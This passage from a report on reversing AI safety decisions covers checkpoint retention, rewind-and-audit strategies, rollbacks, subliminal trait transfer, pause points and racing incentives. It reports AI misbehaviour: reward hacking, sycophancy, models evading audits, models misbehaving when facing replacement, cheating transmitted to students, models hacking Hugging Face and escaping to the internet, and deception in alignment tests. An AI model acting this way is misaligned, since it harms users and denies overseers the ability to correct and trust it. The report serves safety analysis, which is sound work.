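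Staff also need the training data, in the order the model saw it, and the code, including the code that scored the model's answers. With these, they can repeat the run with only the faulty part removed. They should keep the raw outputs from each safety test as well as the scores. If someone later finds that the grader was too lenient, staff can regrade the old outputs and see which earlier models should have failed.

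An old model may no longer work with the systems around it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that returning to an earlier model can require earlier versions of the data processing it depends on, so engineers should roll back the whole configuration. At an AI company, for example, a monitor tuned to the newest model might miss misbehavior by the old one.

The company also needs a record of which judgments each decision relied on. Suppose an AI concludes that a new monitor catches sabotage. The record would list the retirement of the old monitor, three models that staff approved because the new monitor raised no alarms, and two datasets that those models generated. If the conclusion turns out to be wrong, staff can find those six items in the record instead of reconstructing the list from memory.

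Such lists can get long. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced what went into several open models and found 409 datasets, models and other items behind Olmo 3 Instruct, in chains up to eight steps long. The count is a minimum because it depends on what developers documented, and it doesn't cover decisions people made because of a safety judgment.

### Preserving a model, running it and resuming its training

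In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons for treating retirement carefully: some models misbehave in tests when they face replacement, some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and, most speculatively, models might have preferences that matter morally. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and promises to try to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz said the commitment went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

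The four reasons don't include recovering from a wrong safety decision, and the commitment only partly helps with that. It covers models that the company has put to use, but staff who want to rewind a training run need checkpoints from partway through it. It also covers only weights, not optimizer states, data or code. Anthropic may well keep all of these, but it hasn't promised to.

Running an old model is a separate and continuing expense. Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of claude.ai and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for future models. In a safety rollback, the old model has to take over the new one's work at short notice, so the company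 needs enough chips to run it and software that can still load it. The company can check that it has both by rehearsing the switch.

Resuming training is harder still, partly because the company's hardware will have changed. Tao and colleagues designed their checkpoints so that a run can continue on a different arrangement of chips. A company that wants to use year-old checkpoints needs something similar.

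### Rewinding after a failed test

Sam Bowman made rewinding part of an alignment strategy in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), which takes its name from the rails that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. He expects that developers won't understand alignment well enough in time to be confident of any single attempt, but thinks they can catch their failures and try again. The strategy is for early systems that are about as capable as human experts, and works as follows:

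1. Developers take a pretrained model and fine-tune it to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. At several points during fine-tuning, they audit it with many methods in parallel, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior.
3. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, for instance by reading training logs and testing earlier checkpoints.
4. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, correct the cause and train again.
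5. They repeat this until the warning signs are gone. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable.
6. They begin using the model inside and outside the company, keep monitoring it, and return to the third step if serious signs appear.

Developers can look for the cause of a flaw quickly if they kept enough checkpoints. If the flaw persists once it has appeared, they can test the middle checkpoint, rule out half of the range and repeat. With 64 checkpoints, six tests are enough to find the first flawed one. However, a company that saves a checkpoint only every ten days may have to throw away almost ten days of sound training along with the flawed part.

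Anthropic did something like this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions found reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning the model got good scores without doing the work as intended. Changes to the fine-tuning partly fixed this, but Bowman concedes that the released model still took related shortcuts.

Bowman acknowledges that repeated rewinding creates selection pressure, which weakens any reused test. A model that passes only after many rounds may evade the audits and still be dangerously misaligned. He argues that the danger depends on how good and how varied the audits are. With excellent versions of all the methods he lists, he finds it plausible that developers could repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening the audits, though he admits that nobody could be very confident of that figure. With only two or three methods and bad luck, a handful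 of rounds could be too many. He says that the more rounds developers need, the more they should want new audits to introduce late in the process.

A calculation with invented numbers supports his emphasis on variety. Suppose each audit method misses a misaligned model 30% of the time, independently of the others, an aligned model always passes, and developers retrain until a model passes every audit.

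| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Chance that the passing model is misaligned, two methods | Six methods |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 90% | 7% |

With six methods, developers would need an average of about two attempts in the first row and 93 in the second. A company on its fortieth attempt should therefore suspect that its training method rarely produces an aligned model, and trust a pass less than it would have on an early attempt.

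The calculation optimistically assumes that the methods are independent and their miss rates are fixed. If developers adjust the training until a particular warning sign disappears, they may teach the model to hide that sign, which raises the method's miss rate. Bowman therefore wants developers to fix the underlying cause, but they may not be able to tell whether they have. He also expects the strategy to start failing once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because such models might evade the audits in ways no human tester would think of.

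### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company publicly rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

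Before the launch, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests that could inform the launch decision measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results than to these impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

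The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout, and the episode lasted about five.

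OpenAI doesn't discuss why it was able to return to the previous version, but its account suggests several reasons. The company still had that version and knew it worked with the rest of ChatGPT, because it had been in service until a few days earlier. The faulty version also ran under OpenAI's control, and users hadn't had much time to build anything on it. Returning after six months would have been much harder, even if OpenAI had kept the same file.

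The rollback stopped further harm but could not undo bad advice that people had already received. A waiting period might not have prevented that advice either. OpenAI had already tried the model with a small group of users, which can reveal flaws in use, but the trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Two more weeks of the same trial would probably have produced favorable results again. More time would have helped if OpenAI had used it to investigate the testers' unease. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behavioral problems even when the numbers look good.

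### When a successor has learned from the flawed model

A later, harmless fault at OpenAI lasted much longer. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff noticed this in November 2025 but did not find it alarming. After GPT-5.4 showed a larger increase, they traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had favored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

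The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, and many examples had entered the data for training GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, so the company added an instruction to suppress it. Returning to GPT-5.4 would not have helped, because it had the same problem.

Staff could search for goblins because the word is visible. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't reveal it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved an animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they trained a "student" model on them, and the student came to prefer the same animal. Students also picked up misaligned behavior from the numbers, code or written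 reasoning of a misaligned teacher. The effect appeared when both models shared a base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset. The share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's default standing instructions, and to 97.9% with instructions that called the model ChatGPT. But the effect depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also weakened or vanished when the standing instructions differed between training and testing. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for traits to spread.

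In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that more worrying traits can also pass through numbers. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with male names. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which contain more information than the numbers alone. All of them were trained with LoRA, so the experiments don't resolve Nief and colleagues' objection.

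How much this matters in large-scale training is therefore uncertain. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, cite one reason for concern from an earlier study of realistic training, where filtering out examples of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. In their own experiments, misalignment passed to students even when the students wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. Further training on good examples, or with an aligned teacher, restored the students' alignment. However, they measured openly harmful answers, and a company could not so easily confirm that it had removed a trait its tests had missed.

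If a company finds a serious flaw in a model, it should list everything the model wrote or graded for later training, and return each successor to a checkpoint saved before it trained on that material. If a successor trained on the material from the start, no such checkpoint exists and the company has to restart the run. Using a newly pretrained base might block subliminal transfer, but a model on any base can learn a flaw that is visible in its training data.

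### Copies, conclusions and attached users

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. If it later finds a flaw, it can use its saved checkpoint to study the flaw and release a repaired version, but people who downloaded the original can keep using it, including any who want it because of the flaw.

Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't change what staff believe or bring back skills they have lost. A company might drop a slow safety test because an AI concluded it was unnecessary, then move the test's team to other work. If that conclusion turns out to be wrong, the company may still have the test's code but nobody who remembers how to interpret borderline results. Keeping an earlier way of working available means keeping people who can still do it, for example by having them run the old test once a month.

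Users can resist as well. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described depending on the model, for instance in creative work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people objected but not how common the feeling was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) lists reasons users objected, including the lack of an equivalent substitute and a belief that they had a right to choose.

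OpenAI (2026) said some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, six months after first attempting to do so. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some users still revolted.

OpenAI could give in to users because it was replacing an old product, not removing a dangerous one. But the case suggests that keeping a model can work against safety. A company that can restore a model at any time will face pressure to do so, and users may miss the model partly because of a flaw such as flattery.

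### Losses that only a delay can prevent

Keeping old checkpoints makes a decision easier to undo and so extends the time in which it can be reversed. How much this helps depends on whether the damage is in something the company still controls.

| Loss | What retention can do | What a delay can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuning run goes wrong | Limit the loss to work since the last sound checkpoint | Little more |
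| Staff adopt a flawed method | Restore the old method, if people can still operate it | Keep the old method in use until the flaw surfaces |
| A successor trains on flawed outputs | Allow a restart from before they came in, if a checkpoint exists | Keep them out of the training data |
| Users come to depend on a flawed model | Offer them an older model | Let the flaw surface before they depend on it |
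| Users act on bad advice | Stop further advice, but not undo its effects | Prevent the advice, if testers find the flaw first |
| Weights become public | Support a repaired version, but not recall the copies | Keep the weights private until the flaw surfaces |

Suppose a flaw takes 45 days to surface. If good checkpoints and records give a company 60 days to undo a change of method instead of 20, it can adopt the method at once and still recover. Checkpoints cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, so only a delay of more than 45 days would let the company find the flaw before publication. A company that keeps good checkpoints and records can therefore reserve its longest delays for steps they cannot reverse, such as publishing weights or training successors on a model's outputs.

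## Pause points tied to capability thresholds

A pause point is a commitment that if a model reaches capability X, development will stop until safeguard Y exists. X might be the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help, and Y might be a computing environment that the model cannot escape.

A pause point has no fixed end date, so it also protects against flaws that would still be undiscovered when a waiting period ended, if the conditions for resuming include finding them. But someone has to measure the capability that triggers the pause and judge whether those conditions have been met, and both are harder than counting days.

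### What the companies promised

The first company frameworks date from 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies signed similar commitments, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

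Under such frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance a capability that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training build a biological weapon. They then test for it. They might ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model improves their success rate.

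Two of the companies later loosened their promises. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to remain more protective than that rival. Anthropic went further and withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that a developer who paused alone could leave the world less safe.

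The companies' thresholds for AI that does AI research differ considerably.

| Framework | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall progress is at least twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | No binding promise to pause |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
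| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI substantially accelerates AI progress, or could fully automate any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

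A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Only OpenAI's "Critical" level is a pause point in the strict sense. Its literal wording lets OpenAI resume once the company has specified the safeguards, even if it has not built them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Because this condition depends entirely on what the company believes, outsiders cannot test whether it has been met.

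### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in the table. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Her view follows from METR's central estimate, but METR's range is wide enough that progress could be well short of the threshold or well past it.

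Cotra's arithmetic also suggests that a threshold for overall progress gives a late warning. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding those algorithms, labor has to grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because good ideas become harder to find, she guesses that labor now has to grow about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

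By the time overall progress has doubled, AI may be doing most of the research that the pause point was supposed to limit. OpenAI's lagging measure has the same weakness, since a company must sustain the faster pace for months before the measure registers it. If a flawed model caused the acceleration, it will also have spent those months shaping its successors.

### The case for a condition

In 2023, some researchers who opposed a blanket pause on models stronger than GPT-4 proposed a conditional pause. Their main argument was that a conditional pause would begin later, so researchers could spend it studying flaws that only more powerful models have. They would also have clearer evidence of danger by then, which could make people willing to pause for longer.

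A conditional pause is easier to support politically because it requires fewer concessions at the start. Many people who would reject a halt today can accept that nobody should build a system that tests have shown to be very dangerous, and no company has to give up work already under way. Unlike a blanket pause, it also gives developers a reason to build the safeguard early, so that they can avoid a long stop.

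An unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to evade, and a test that fails to detect a capability cannot delay it. Supporters of conditional pauses reply that a low threshold leaves room for error. One suggestion was to pause once a model could do 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability on each. If ten such tasks were all necessary, a model that succeeded at each 80% of the time would complete all ten only about 11% of the time. The pause would therefore begin before the model could reliably copy itself and survive.

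That margin helps only if the company acts on the result. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, disputes that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than an unconditional one. The pauses he discusses depend on what rivals do, so a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which he thinks companies rarely do. Evidence about capability can be just as ambiguous, as the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold shows.

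### Why capability is hard to measure

Open Philanthropy warned that conditional commitments depend on accurate evaluations and that evaluations were not on track to support such commitments. One cause is saturation. When models solve nearly every task in a test, evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to get around this by combining many tests. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a method that places models and tests on a single scale. In the simplest version, a model's chance p of solving a task depends only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty:

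ability − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A model therefore doesn't have to take every test, and a new, harder test can join the scale as long as some models have taken both it and older ones. But the scale becomes unreliable for models that score near the top of a test. Raising a score from 50% to 67% adds about 0.7 to a model's estimated ability, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.5%. On a test of 200 tasks, the second gain is a single task, so one error in the answer key could produce or hide it.

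Harder tests are slow and expensive to make, and research ability is especially hard to test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR write that research-related abilities are getting harder to measure. METR rates a task by how long people take to finish it. Its November update added tasks much longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. On another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

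Those results suggest that AI is still weak at some of the judgment research requires. They also make a threshold hard to place. A company could base it on coding, which is fairly easy to measure, but models may cross that threshold long before they can run a research program. If the company bases it on judgment, whether a model has crossed it depends on a few experts' opinions of a few pieces of work.

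### A limit based on prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that does not depend on choosing the right tasks in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the right token, and a loss of 0.69 to about 50%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

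Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until people can understand and monitor AI to a stated standard. His example of a standard is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. With this pause point, developers would stop at the agreed loss and continue once they had the better monitor.

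Such a limit looks more urgent now that pretraining loss is falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If the latest model's loss were 0.02 above the limit, later models would reach the limit in about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with about eleven months at the old one. A company that tests only every three months could therefore pass the limit between tests.

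Companies would also have to agree on how to calculate the loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. The one that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,800 has a loss of 0.65 and appears to have passed Pachocki's window already. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would still need to use the same test data.

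A developer could also manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They think a simple version of the limit would still do some good, though less than other ways of pacing.

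### How a loss limit could favor reinforcement learning

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

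| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A company that reached the limit would therefore have a strong incentive to put its computing power into reinforcement learning, where it could keep improving its models without changing the measured figure. This could make models more dangerous at a given level of ability. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can teach a model to cheat the grader, and OpenAI counts its largest reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work because they combine strong models with tools and network access. *The Case Against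 a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another problem that Anthropic raised: companies could spend the time at the limit finding better training methods, then make a large jump in capability as soon as it was lifted.

These objections apply to using loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Larsen and colleagues note that he himself listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses. Kaplan's alternative, according to oaoage, combines several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Using several measures would make it harder for a company to evade the limit by shifting effort from one kind of training to another.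 But developers would have to agree on what happens when one measure crosses its threshold and the others do not.

### Safety cases as the trigger

Capability thresholds determine when development should stop. Amodei's proposed law would let it resume once safety and security had improved to match. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also favors blocking models over capping computing power. Under either approach, somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and would usually base that judgment on a safety case.

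In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, the AI Futures Project opposes relying on safety cases to set the pace for now, mainly for practical reasons. In August, it said a well-run risk-based system would be ideal because it would reward companies for being safer. Companies would have a reason to jointly adopt an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but much safer, for example, because each would lower its own risk rating. A compute cap gives them no such reason. Under a risk-based system, companies could also move ahead when the evidence of safety was strong, which would give researchers better models to study.

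But assessing risk is subjective, so the system would work badly under an incompetent or malicious government. Lifland thinks contested decisions are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. Larsen and colleagues add that a company can game a requirement for a viable safety case more easily than a numerical limit on loss.

*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* gives an example of how strong a safety case must be to meet a target of 0.25% existential risk. Even under several optimistic assumptions, the developer needs evidence that is 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. Without those assumptions, the evidence must be much stronger. If a model has a 20% chance of scheming and every scheming model would cause a catastrophe, reducing the risk to 0.25% takes evidence about 100 times as likely if the model is safe. Suppose a scheming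 model passes an audit 30% of the time. A pass is then only 3.3 times as likely if the model is safe, so the model would need to pass four such audits, all independent.

Under the same law, a regulator who insisted on that standard might stop development for years, while one who accepted less could approve almost anything. The AI Futures Project's preference for a cap therefore makes sense, because a cap slows research even if everyone misjudges the risk. Hubinger and Amodei's argument is stronger for a single model that is clearly dangerous, because a cap would let the company keep using that model, only more slowly.

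The two sides disagree less than the title of the group's post suggests. Lifland agrees that government should be able to block training and deployment, despite what he calls huge problems, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. Both sides' plans face the difficulty that AI systems will probably write much of any safety case, so the decision to end a pause would itself be a safety judgment made by AI.

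### The delays of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered only while investigating the hack that models it had been training could all reach what amounted to a shared message board. By then, months of training had built on the mistake. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during testing.

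OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the affected projects one at a time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some projects resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes before they could resume.

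Separately, on August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the hack, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. On August 18, it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to gather the evidence of alignment that OpenAI wanted before starting the large one. Many Astra projects also stayed paused until they met a stricter security standard, with safety and alignment work given priority.

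The company also adopted a pause point for suspicious activity during a run. Its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding such activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The trigger is clear, and stopping one run for an afternoon delays work only slightly, but the rule covers only behavior that the monitoring system detects.

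OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. The pause did not cover weaker models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

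Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI never set a new date for that release and instead released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security, and mainly needed time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He says no incident prompted the delay. Other research continued, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only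 a few days. One commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the company has not said exactly what the new standard requires.

| Delay | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming | Threshold set in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt to risky model use in research | Hugging Face hack | Varied by project | New security controls | No |
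| OpenAI's August training pause | The hack, and Astra's possible "Critical" rating | Two weeks, with the largest run held longer | Safer environments, wider monitoring and, for the largest run, evidence of alignment | Partly |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model gained internet access | 11 days | Stronger containment | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Never released | None, since a successor replaced it | Company standards, but no published capability threshold |
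| Anthropic's pretraining | Decision to raise its standards | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | No |

Only the August pause involved a published capability threshold, and the hack was also a cause. OpenAI had defined the threshold in advance, but it wrote many of the accompanying security requirements in the weeks after the incident. It also kept training and testing Astra where the new controls allowed. Read strictly, its framework required OpenAI to halt all further development if the "Critical" rating was confirmed, but OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra "may" qualify. None of the delays responded to a threshold for AI research, though Anthropic had told investors that it might soon reach one.

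The record is therefore stronger evidence that companies will pause after a visible failure than that they will pause at a threshold they set in advance. Waiting for a visible failure is a poor way to catch errors that stay hidden for months.

### A limit set by law

The SAFE AI Act, a draft before the US Congress, could make such limits binding. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Limits on growth go beyond a pause point because they could slow a company before any of its models became dangerous. The regulator would still have to choose how to measure growth, and would face the difficulties that Pachocki and Kaplan describe.

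The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If OpenAI's loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would fall by about 0.23 in that time. GPT-4.5's loss is less than 0.20 above the window where Pachocki expects transformative new abilities.

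## Competitive pressure against waiting

Until a law requires every developer to wait, a company that waits bears the disadvantages alone and gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Each developer may sincerely prefer that they all wait, but still race because it expects the others to.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative payoffs for two rival countries facing this choice, and the same reasoning applies to two companies. The table shows one side's payoffs.

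| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This side races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and receive 1.0. Each would have received 2.5 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides is 10% if both wait, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Each side races anyway, because it could gain sole control of the technology if the other waits and would lose its share of control if it waited alone.

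### How much caution a lead can pay for

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model how careful the winner of such a race will be. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

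Suppose the teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Letting the leader win is at least as good when s is no more than Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would let it be completely safe.

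Extra teams can make the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are then usually closer together. Armstrong and his coauthors also found, to their surprise, that danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety than one who doesn't know.

### Fourteen days alone, 60 to 90 by law

A waiting period is a safety measure that uses up a company's lead. If each new model makes research about 1.46 times as fast, as estimated earlier, then over six generations of models a 14-day wait sets a company back about 26 days, a 60-day wait about 114 and a 90-day wait about 170. If its closest rival is 60 days behind and doesn't wait, the company keeps 34 days of its lead under the 14-day rule but ends up 54 days behind under the 60-day rule. If the law requires both companies to wait 60 days, each loses 114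 days and the gap stays at 60.

Anthropic's choice to wait 14 days while recommending 60 to 90 in law is therefore what one would expect from a company that wants longer waits but can't sustain them alone, and also from one that wants to look careful while giving up little. The gap is thus weak evidence of its motive. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic lengthening its wait when its lead grew, or still supporting the law once a bill was close to passing.

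Investors didn't seem to consider the 14 days a serious handicap. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the small loss in the example.

Anthropic's other delay may cost it more. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling the six-week postponement "very substantial" and reports that the company is moving over 100 staff to safety work. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Both can be right, because Anthropic can lose a lot of revenue if a rival has the better product for six weeks, even if its research hardly slows.

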